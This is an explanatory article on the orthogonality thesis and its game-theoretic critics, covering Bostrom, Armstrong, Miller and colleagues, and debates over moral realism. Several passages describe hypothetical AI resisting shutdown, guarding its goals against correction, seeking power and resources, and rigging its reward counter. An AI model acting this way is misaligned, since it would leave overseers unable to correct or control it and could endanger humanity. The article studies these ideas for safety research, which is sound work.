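# The Orthogonality Thesis in AI Alignment and the Game-Theoretic Responses to It

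## What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any human might care only about paperclips. Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous often start from this thesis, because it implies that a machine could be intelligent enough to threaten humanity without being good enough to refrain.

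A large share of the thesis's critics draw on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They argue that intelligent agents have to live among other agents, and that this will lead them to cooperate or make their goals converge. Whether such an argument succeeds depends a good deal on which version of the thesis it targets, because people have used the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least four different claims.

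### Bostrom's statement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that an agent could exist with almost any combination of intelligence and final goals.

The best-known illustration comes from an earlier paper, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It describes a superintelligence (a mind far better than the best human ones at practically everything) whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. Its well-meaning designers made a mistake in choosing its goals, and it converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The machine need not be malicious or stupid to do this. It may understand perfectly well that people would rather live, but that preference doesn't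 count toward its goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He deliberately leaves wisdom and decency out of the definition. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom does not need to agree or disagree, because the man could still plan his life, including the painful Tuesdays, with perfect skill, and the thesis concerns only that skill.

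An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve a final goal, as a chess player captures the queen to help reach checkmate. Writers usually express final goals as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. For a pure paperclip maximiser, that number is the count of paperclips, so it prefers an outcome with eleven paperclips to one with ten, however else the two differ. In this framework, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

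Bostrom hedged the thesis with "more or less" and "in principle", and he named the exceptions he had in mind. A very complex goal would not fit in a very simple mind's memory. An agent only counts as having a goal if the goal connects to its decisions, and that connection takes processing power. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Armstrong's longer defence of the thesis, in *General purpose intelligence*, is blunter and grants that "taken literally" it is false. Some goals would take five planets' worth of material to write down, and no agent could act on them at a useful speed. Others, like the wish to be an idiot, refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong sets both kinds aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. He also gives up the idea that goals "freely vary". His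 version covers which agents could exist, but not what happens to an agent's goals as it becomes more intelligent. Many of the critics argue about how goals change over time under pressure from other agents, which his version doesn't address.

### Instrumental convergence and the protection of goals

The orthogonality thesis alone does not predict what a paperclip maximiser would do. Bostrom pairs it with a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental goals, because a few things are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that computes digits of pi both need electricity. Bostrom proposes five such instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

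Giving an agent a modest goal may not stop it from acquiring more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but as long as checking sacrifices nothing the agent cares about and no other action scores higher, it keeps checking and acquiring the means to check.

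Bostrom's argument for unlimited resource acquisition applies most clearly to a superintelligence without serious rivals. He concedes that expansion may not benefit agents competing with others of similar power, and that strategic considerations complicate the analysis in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend". The game-theoretic critics focus on competition between such agents.

Of Bostrom's five candidates, the one that matters most to them is goal-content integrity, an agent's tendency to protect its present final goals. An agent judges its options by the goals it has now. If those goals changed, its future self would work for the new ones instead, so by its present goals the change is usually a loss, and the agent has a reason to prevent it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates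 this with Gandhi and a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he does not want people to die and foresees that he would murder some after taking it. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill for benevolence on the same grounds, since its benevolent successor would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust its promises.

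*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to protect those goals. If an agent drops a goal on Monday and does nothing for it on Tuesday, it no longer has the goal on Tuesday, so it never neglects a goal while holding it. A critic on the online forum LessWrong answered with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal before the second day unless she presses a button that preserves it. The critic argued that if she doesn't press the button, she goes wrong at the moment of that decision, because she still wants the wall blue and knowingly chooses something that will keep it from becoming blue.

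Another exchange in the same discussion showed how much turns on the way one writes the goal down. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be the states of the world at successive times, V₀ the agent's values now, and V₁, V₂, V₃ its values at those later times. One kind of agent maximises the expected value of

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

It scores every future state by its present values, and so it will guard them. Another kind maximises the expected value of

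V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent could score each future state by whatever values it will hold when that state arrives. Such an agent would have no reason to protect its current goals and would prefer to replace them at once with goals that are trivially easy to satisfy. Southan and colleagues are therefore right that goal protection does not follow from instrumental rationality alone. It does follow when the agent also judges the future by its present goals, and Bostrom and most of his critics have such agents in mind.

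### Four claims under one name

| Claim | What it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak orthogonality | For more or less any pair of intelligence level and final goal, some environment exists in which the two are compatible. | A broad class of goals that no highly intelligent agent could have anywhere |
| Strong orthogonality | In any given environment, more or less any pair of intelligence level and final goal is compatible. | An environment in which intelligent agents cannot keep most of the goals they might start with |
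| Predictive version | The AI systems people actually build will show little or no link between capability and goals. | A regular link between the two in real systems |
| Inference to catastrophe | An AI with goals alien to ours will destroy or disempower us. | A reason why such an AI would lack the motive or the power |

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström introduced the distinction between weak and strong orthogonality in their 2020 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They noticed that Bostrom's phrase "can freely vary" leaves out the agent's surroundings. An AI far more powerful than everyone else can keep whatever goal it has, but an AI among near-equals who can partly see what it wants and treat it accordingly may do better by changing its goal. If so, strong orthogonality is false, but weak orthogonality still holds because an AI without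 rivals is still possible. Bostrom's phrase "in principle" fits the weak version better.

Critics of the orthogonality thesis can easily overstate their results. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* appeared as a preprint in January 2020. The version that the journal *Philosophies* published that December has the word "Strong" before "Orthogonality Thesis" in its title, and a new statement in its abstract that nothing in the analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of AGI.

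Yudkowsky uses "strong form" in a different sense. In the Arbital entry, the strong form holds that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself. Suppose aliens offered humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as people who do it for the money. Its mind needs no distortion or blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. Some goals are still hard or impossible in themselves. For example, nobody, paid or unpaid, could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

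Yudkowsky says the strong form would be false if an agent had special trouble continuing to care about paperclips, or designing a successor that cared about them, and the trouble vanished when the goal was to be nice to all sapient life. His claim concerns an agent's internal reasoning, whereas strong orthogonality in the sense of Miller and colleagues concerns the agent's fit with its surroundings. If the world were full of rivals who punished anyone that valued paperclips, their version would be false, but his would be unaffected. From here on, "strong orthogonality" refers to their version.

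Only evidence about real systems can settle the predictive version of the thesis. Proving that a benevolent chess champion and a murderous one are both possible doesn't show which of them a company is likely to build. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper (2022) complains that people who worry about AI defend the bare possibility of an unfriendly superintelligence, which is easy, and then speak as if they had shown it to be likely. Cooper calls this a motte-and-bailey argument, after the medieval castle whose defenders lived in an open yard (the bailey) and retreated to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked.

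This charge seems fair against loose usage of the thesis and half right against Bostrom. He states in his 2012 paper that the thesis is about logical possibility, and he sets out ways to predict an AI's goals, such as from the intentions of competent designers or from the human brain that a digital mind copies. But he also remarks that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand grains, would be easier to create than one with human-like values, which is a forecast that the thesis does not support. Bostrom went further in 2014, describing existential catastrophe as "the default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence, in a passage quoted in Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*.

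Critics also conflate different versions of the thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic for assuming an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper argues that the two evolved together in living things, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Bostrom could accept this account of organisms. He expects an intelligent alien to care about food, injury and offspring because evolution would have shaped it, and he claims only that an artificial mind need not. The paper's point about organisms bears only on the predictive version of the thesis, and only to the extent that engineers build AI by a process that resembles evolution.

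The argument that AI will lead to catastrophe needs much more than orthogonality. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lays it out as three claims: most possible goals tend to lead agents to seek power; nobody can be very confident, before releasing an AI, of having trained that tendency out of it; and a superhuman AI that seeks power would be catastrophic for humanity. Orthogonality supports only the second claim, and only together with a separate premise that giving an AI the right values is hard.

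Tarsney then examines the starting point and partly upholds it. Power is useful for most goals in a sense that can be made mathematically precise, but in many situations we can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing the agent's goals. The tendency is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

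Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He splits instrumental convergence into three increasingly strong claims. The weakest is that certain things, including power, would help most agents to reach their goals. A stronger one is that most agents will pursue those things. The strongest is that they will pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last supports a forecast of catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that writers tend to establish the first and assume the rest. He observes that money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

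The example is persuasive for an agent with many values. But a pure paperclip maximiser has no other value to restrain it, and according to weak orthogonality such an agent could exist. Thorstad's objection therefore relies partly on a view about which AI systems people will build, and that view depends on the same evidence as the predictive version of the thesis.

An argument can refute any one of these claims without refuting the others, so the following sections match each response to the claim it challenges.

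### The game theory that the responses use

Suppose one AI values only paperclips, another values only thumbtacks, and they have agreed to divide a supply of steel. Each can cooperate by keeping to its share or defect by taking more. The table gives each AI's utility for every outcome, with the paperclip AI's number first.

| | Thumbtack AI cooperates | Thumbtack AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip AI cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
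| **Paperclip AI defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. The paperclip AI does better by defecting whatever the thumbtack AI does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the thumbtack AI cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the thumbtack AI defects. The thumbtack AI faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. More intelligence does not help, since a smarter player only reaches the same conclusion sooner. A credible commitment could help. This is a promise or threat that others believe because the agent will want to carry it out when the time comes.

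Repetition changes the result. Suppose the two AIs divide steel every month, with no known last month, and that each follows a simple rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. How well the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one period from now is worth today. A patient agent's discount factor is near 1. An AI that keeps to the deal gets 3 every month, which is worth

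3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An AI that breaks the deal gets 5 once and 1 in every month afterwards, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping to the deal is at least as good as betraying it if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If next month's payoff counts for at least half as much as this month's, neither AI gains by betrayal.

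Cooperation is an instrumental goal for the paperclip AI, not a sign of kindness, so the AI may cooperate for a thousand years without caring any more about thumbtacks. Such cooperation is therefore no evidence against weak or strong orthogonality, both of which concern final goals. It could still weaken the inference to catastrophe if an AI benefited from cooperating with humans.

The more an agent gains from one betrayal, the more patient it has to be for the threat of punishment to deter it. For this reason, Miller and colleagues warn that a reputation for honesty does not always suffice to create trust. A milder punishment also requires more patience. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2.5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If one AI expected soon to be so strong that the other could not punish it at all, no degree of patience would make the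 threat work. Cooperation also fails if both AIs know which month is the last, because neither has a reason to cooperate in that month, hence none in the month before, and so on back to the first.

Repetition doesn't make cooperation the only equilibrium either. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game however patient the players are, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Many other equilibria lie between permanent defection and full cooperation. Roughly, by the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium exists for any achievable division of payoffs that gives each player, on average, more than the others could hold it down to. In the steel game, the others can hold a player down to 1.

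Even quite unfair bargains can meet this condition. Suppose both AIs cooperate in odd months, while in even months the paperclip AI defects and the thumbtack AI cooperates. The paperclip AI averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4 a month and the thumbtack AI (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. If the thumbtack AI ever broke the bargain, both AIs would defect permanently, and it would get only 1 a month from then on. With a discount factor of 0.85, it does better to keep to the bargain. Anyone who argues from repeated games that intelligent agents will live together peacefully has to explain why the agents would settle on mutual cooperation when bargains like this one are just as stable.

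## Philosophical arguments for and against the thesis

The oldest argument for the orthogonality thesis goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. Bostrom uses Hume's view against the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would form certain beliefs, such as that killing is wrong, and that these beliefs would motivate it to act accordingly. If Hume was right, the agent would also need a desire not to do wrong, and intelligence does not supply one.

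Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, so Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true without it. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override anything its beliefs motivate it to do, as a smoker can sincerely believe that she should quit and still light another cigarette. An agent might become extremely intelligent without forming the kind of belief that motivates by itself. Or engineers might build a powerful planner so alien that nothing inside it functions as a belief or a desire, in which case the objections of Hume's critics would not apply to it. Any one of these would be enough to support the thesis, provided that it is possible for almost any goal.

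Arbital presents a version of the argument that relies less on Hume. People can find out whether the sun is shining without deciding whether it is better to be outdoors. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser can choose its actions by answering only factual questions about how many paperclips each action would produce and which would produce the most. It could take a person apart for raw material without disagreeing with humans about the value of human life, because it never considers the question.

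A sceptic may object that such reasoning proves too much, since it would equally show that a genius could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes this about the crudest argument for the thesis, which appeals to the number of possible minds. If a million bits specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that none of them has some property has that many chances to be false. This argument supports the possibility of a genius who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 as much as that of a paperclip maximiser. But an agent that adds wrongly will miscount its steel, while a preference for paperclips need not distort any of its predictions. Anyone who thinks that wanting paperclips is the same kind of mistake as bad arithmetic should be able to name something that the paperclip maximiser would get wrong about the world.

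### Armstrong's possible agents

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong tries to show that agents with arbitrary goals could exist by describing how one might get them. The easiest case is a program with an explicit utility function, because a programmer could replace the function without changing the planning machinery. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* criticizes classical decision theory for assuming this separation by treating what an agent knows and what it values as independent variables. The criticism is fair, and Armstrong largely anticipates it. He calls the thesis trivially true of programs with an explicit utility function, then argues that it also holds for agents without a separate one, such as neural networks, evolved programs and people.

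The argument begins with AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, revises the weights as observations come in, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. The design works with any reward signal, and no other reward-maximising agent does better by more than a fixed amount. Rewarding AIXI whenever the world moves closer to a goal gives it that goal.

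Using AIXI to support the orthogonality thesis raises two difficulties. First, AIXI is uncomputable, which means that no computer of any size could run it, and even its computable relatives need impractical amounts of computing power. Second, Arbital points out that AIXItl, one of these relatives, can only have goals about its own sensory data, and that it would be hard to give it a goal about the number of diamonds in the world. An agent rewarded for each paperclip that a counter registers has as much reason to rig the counter as to make paperclips. AIXI therefore shows that intelligence can serve any reward signal, but not that it can serve any goal.

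Armstrong then moves to agents that could physically exist. Suppose that an AIXI-like being with goal G and unlimited resources set out to design and train an agent for our world that would pursue G effectively. If it could succeed, such an agent is possible, and it does not matter that the designer isn't. Much hangs on that "if". Armstrong supports it by listing what someone who denies the thesis has to believe about at least one goal G:

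- The unlimited designer would fail.
- A human society would fail too, even with a million years, huge resources and every incentive to succeed.
- No course of training and no evolutionary pressure could ever produce an efficient agent with goal G.
- A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not pursue it efficiently either.

This argument does more to shift the burden of proof to critics than to prove the thesis. But that burden is heavy, and the last item is especially hard to believe when the goal is making paperclips.

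Armstrong argues that if engineers can build an AI of roughly human ability at all, they can probably build one with any goal that people have actually had, from those of saints to those of serial killers. For stranger goals, he uses an analogy with extortion. A person held at gunpoint will diligently file papers or count sand without becoming any less intelligent. Similarly, an AI could include a simple component that measures progress towards a goal G and punishes or erases the rest of the system when progress stalls. The system as a whole would then pursue G, even if the only goal of its most intelligent part were to survive.

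Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superintelligence, because people would have to reach it by some process, such as repeated self-improvement, that might rule out some goals. He distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail. According to "convergence", every superintelligence that humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. According to "incompleteness", there are large categories of goals that no such superintelligence could have. If convergence were true, designers with almost any goal would fail to build a superintelligence that shares it, even if they foresaw the problem and did everything they could to prevent it.

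His best argument here concerns oracles, meaning superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI with goal G could ask an oracle what each available action would lead to, then pick the one that serves G best. Together, the two would make up a superintelligence with goal G. Someone who denies the thesis must therefore say that nobody could build an oracle, or that its answers would stop being accurate when they served the wrong goal.

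Armstrong says that his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for agents that humans could build, but do not prove it. He also concedes that they work less well against incompleteness than against convergence, which matters because a critic only has to show incompleteness to refute the thesis.

### Paperclips for pay

A critic might accept that people can pursue paperclips as a means but doubt that any mind could want them for their own sake. Yudkowsky addresses this doubt with the example of aliens who pay for paperclips. The payment explains why a person would care which plan yields the most paperclips, but it plays no part in finding that plan, so a mind with no interest in payment could plan just as well.

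The argument also covers activities that seem to need motives of their own, such as curiosity in the case of physics. If studying physics leads to more paperclips in the long run, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser will recognise this and study physics for that reason. Its lack of curiosity therefore need not make it fall behind more inquisitive rivals.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the strong form of the thesis in the comments on the Arbital entry. He accepted that unbounded agents could probably have any goal, but worried that some goals would be less efficient to pursue. A large mind contains many internal processes, and it may take constant effort to stop some of them from spreading themselves instead of serving the mind's overall goal. An agent that merely wanted to expand its influence could save some of that effort. Practical learning methods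 may also be better suited to goals about sensory data, in which case an agent with a goal about the outside world would have to spend a fixed share of its resources redirecting them.

Christiano thought a modest loss of this kind would be regrettable but far from catastrophic. He imagined two projects racing for dominance, with productivity that varies randomly by a factor of about two. A project with a 5 percent handicap would still have roughly a 48 percent chance of being the more productive one. He added that if some goals are harder to combine with high intelligence, human values are more likely to be among them than the goal of making paperclips. Critics of the thesis usually hope that it is false because intelligence favours goodness, but Christiano's doubts about the thesis do not support that hope.

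### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Many objections to the orthogonality thesis start from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The argument is that a superintelligence built to make paperclips would reason better than any human about every subject, including ethics, so it would discover that making paperclips does not justify sacrificing human lives and would stop.

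Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) treated moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in Bostrom's account and judged the criticisms "far from conclusive". His later paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), stated the objection more precisely. The objection requires that moral realism is true, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth (which Häggström calls moral cognitivism), and that knowing this truth compels the agent to act on it (a form of moral internalism). He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even if all three conditions held, human survival would not be guaranteed. If the true morality required agents to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might have good moral reasons to replace human bodies with something that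 feels more pleasure per kilogram.

Bostrom replies that even the full combination need not refute his thesis. If every fully rational agent would grasp the moral facts and act on them, an agent could still be superb at prediction and planning but lack some other faculty that full rationality requires. Bostrom defines intelligence this narrowly because he wants to predict what powerful systems will do, though the definition may seem to decide the argument in his favor. Arbital similarly argues that an agent able to build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, is just as powerful whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

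The reply assumes that moral insight requires a separate faculty. The online essay *the domain of orthogonality* argues against Bostrom that if moral truths are self-motivating, they would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence levels. A realist could support this by saying that people discover moral truths with the same general reasoning that they use in mathematics. On this view, any superintelligence would have that reasoning ability and would therefore discover moral truths too.

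In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung responds by granting that the AI may answer every ethical question correctly and write excellent ethics papers. But if its only final goal is to maximise paperclips, it still has no motive to do what it knows to be right, and normally no motive to adopt a better goal.

Internalism, in the version Dung considers, holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Internalists have long faced an apparent counterexample in the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory perfectly well and doesn't care. They usually respond that amoralists use the word "ought" without fully meaning it, and so are not making genuine moral judgements. Dung applies this response to an AI that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows for such an AI and implies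 only that its declaration was not a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

Each premise of the objection is fairly popular on its own. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. The true share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

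The philosopher Peter Railton has proposed a more empirical link. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features may depend on each other, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, an AI might not acquire general intelligence without some moral sensitivity, and engineers might not be able to remove that sensitivity without damaging the intelligence. Dung again answers that moral understanding is not moral motivation. That answer is weaker here, since Railton's claim is about what learning tends to produce, and learning might produce both. But as Dung also notes, such a tendency would count against the predictive version of the thesis and not against weak orthogonality.

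Human history is of little help in judging machines, because the people in it all had human brains and human childhoods. Armstrong lists brilliant people who did terrible things, including Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. Dung's own summary of the paper repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception.

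### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize the use of the thesis in arguments about catastrophe. They reconstruct the standard argument as having two premises: (1) superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and (2) any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but at a higher level, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

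Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not rescue the argument for existential risk from AI. People with general intelligence reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a general superintelligence should be able to do so too, which makes orthogonality doubtful. Purely instrumental intelligence seems harmless to them. Go programs already beat every human and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. Müller and Cannon imagine a far more capable Go program that realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could bribe its opponent. They ask why a program that can think of these things could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

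Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program can entertain the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, but it won't necessarily accept it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, and the claim about killing is false if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go. If it means more suffering, the program can recognize that the claim is true and remain indifferent.

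Häggström relies on goal-content integrity to argue that reflection will rarely change an AI's goals. A paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead will judge the change by its present goal and nearly always reject it, with exceptions such as coercion by a stronger AI.

This seems to answer the charge of equivocation. An AI that starts to think about its power supply has learned more about means, but this doesn't give it a new standard for judging ends. The argument for risk also requires a weaker premise than the one Müller and Cannon attribute to it. Tarsney states the orthogonality premise as the claim that great intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goals, which is much easier to defend than the claim that great intelligence is compatible with any final goal.

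The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not come to see that another goal was worthier. Häggström answered that an AI that switched goals for that reason had never been a pure paperclip maximiser. He now grants that this answer is somewhat circular, because it presupposes that stable final goals are possible. Humans do revise their aims, and Häggström suggests that this is because they are confused about what they ultimately want. That may be true, but AI systems might be confused in the same way.

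### Between independence and convergence

Häggström credits Armstrong with a helpful picture of the remaining possibilities, in which an AI's goal is a point that moves as the AI revises it. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There might also be some intermediate number of resting places, in which case designers would have to start the AI near a good one.

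The AI theorist Jessica Taylor defends a view in this middle ground, which she calls obliqueness. In her view, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but does not lead all agents to the same ones. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay that builds on Taylor's work, summarises the idea as the view that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that are unaffected by it.

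One of Taylor's reasons is that agents state their goals in terms of what they think exists, and learning changes what they think exists. A commenter on the Arbital entry asked about an agent that wants to maximise phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought escaped from burning things. Once the agent learns modern chemistry, it has to drop the goal or reinterpret it, and the original goal doesn't specify how to reinterpret it. A goal about paperclips is more likely to survive learning, but the same commenter wondered what a paperclip maximiser would count as a paperclip after learning that static electricity can hold papers together.

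Taylor also argues that the line between beliefs and values is partly arbitrary. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(a, w),

where P(w) is the probability of the world being in state w and U(a, w) is the utility of taking action a in that state. Only the products matter. Suppose one agent thinks a hidden coin equally likely to show heads or tails and values paperclips the same either way. Another thinks heads twice as likely as tails but values paperclips half as much if the coin shows heads. The first gives the two cases weights of 1/2 and 1/2, the second 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Both weigh the cases equally, so they always make the same choices, and nobody could tell from their behaviour which of their differences lie in belief and which in value.

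This is a good reason to be cautious about inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. It is less persuasive as an argument about the agent's internal workings, because a program could store its utility function in a separate file even if an observer couldn't infer the contents. The point about phlogiston is a more fundamental objection, but it counts against Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis and not against weak orthogonality, since an AI that revises its idea of a paperclip does not thereby come closer to caring about people. Taylor also accepts that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible.

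In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that keeping an AI's goals separable from its capabilities takes extra computation. In the design that best fits the thesis, a world model predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function scores those consequences, and a planner picks the best action. Engineers can replace the reward function and keep the rest. But planning afresh at every step takes a lot of computation, so they often train a network to choose an action directly from the situation. What such a network learns for one reward may be useless for another, and it may never learn facts irrelevant to its own reward.

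Millidge distinguishes designing an AI for any goal from building a single AI that can switch between arbitrary goals while it runs, and claims only that the switching is inefficient. Readers objected that the orthogonality thesis had always been about design, and Millidge conceded that the distinction deserved more prominence. The inefficiency does not obviously favour good goals, because a machine that permanently specialises in making paperclips avoids it just as well as one that specialises in medicine.

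### Possible agents and actual ones

These arguments make a strong case for weak orthogonality. The main objection, the Moral Realism Tall Order, requires several disputed doctrines to all be true, and Bostrom and Dung have plausible replies even if they are. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but disputes "empirical orthogonality", the expectation that such goals would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition.

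Reasoning about possible minds cannot settle that dispute. Dung leaves open whether developers could train an AI to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks using any reward, or whether some abilities only develop alongside certain goals, and experiments are needed to find out. Competition raises a different problem. Strong orthogonality also has to hold for agents surrounded by others, but nearly all the agents in these arguments reason alone.

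## Agents that change their own goals to gain trust

A paperclip maximiser with no rivals has good reason to protect its goal. But if other agents can see its goal and use that to decide whether to trade with it, attack it or switch it off, it may end up with more paperclips if it stops being a pure paperclip maximiser.

Miller and colleagues (2020) base their case against strong orthogonality on this possibility. They accept the standard picture of a rational agent with a utility function, but argue that such an agent would often rewrite it.

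### Early exceptions to goal preservation

The idea is about as old as the argument for goal preservation. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and would guard its utility function. He allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because a machine has to store its utility function physically. An agent might value something about the stored function itself, such as how long it reads zero. An agent with a very large utility function might delete parts that it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might add a desire for retribution, even retribution that leaves it worse off, and then show its opponent the change so that the opponent is less likely to attack. Omohundro credited this last case to the researcher Carl Shulman and found it the most interesting, but he treated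 all three as oddities.

Bostrom lists four similar reasons an agent might change its own goals. Storing goals takes resources. The agent may have preferences about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. Other agents may also have preferences about its goals, which gives it a reason to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. The fourth reason is social signalling. An agent may miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side, so it might make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify that it has. Bostrom also gives an example of people willingly changing their goals. Those who decide to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children at the time.

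By 2018 the contract case was standard enough that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentioned it in two sentences as an exception to goal preservation. Miller and colleagues think such situations are extremely common and therefore count against the orthogonality thesis.

### Three conditions and a riddle

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function:

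1. Judged by its present utility function, the AI expects to do better if it changes that function.
2. The AI cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first condition is probably both necessary and sufficient, but it will seldom hold unless the other two do.

The first condition seems impossible to meet. Let U be the AI's present utility function and U′ the one it is considering, and let π and π′ be the best behaviours under U and U′ respectively. The condition requires π′ to score higher than π under U, but π is by definition the behaviour that scores highest under U. And if π′ did score higher, the AI could apparently do π′ and keep U.

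The solution is that changing U can be part of the best behaviour. The paper describes a villain who holds a gun to the AI's head and has a scanner that reads utility functions. Unless the AI changes its utility function, he will shoot it and then destroy everything it values. He responds only to the AI's utility function, so it can't satisfy him by acting differently, and the best plan by the standard of U begins with replacing U.

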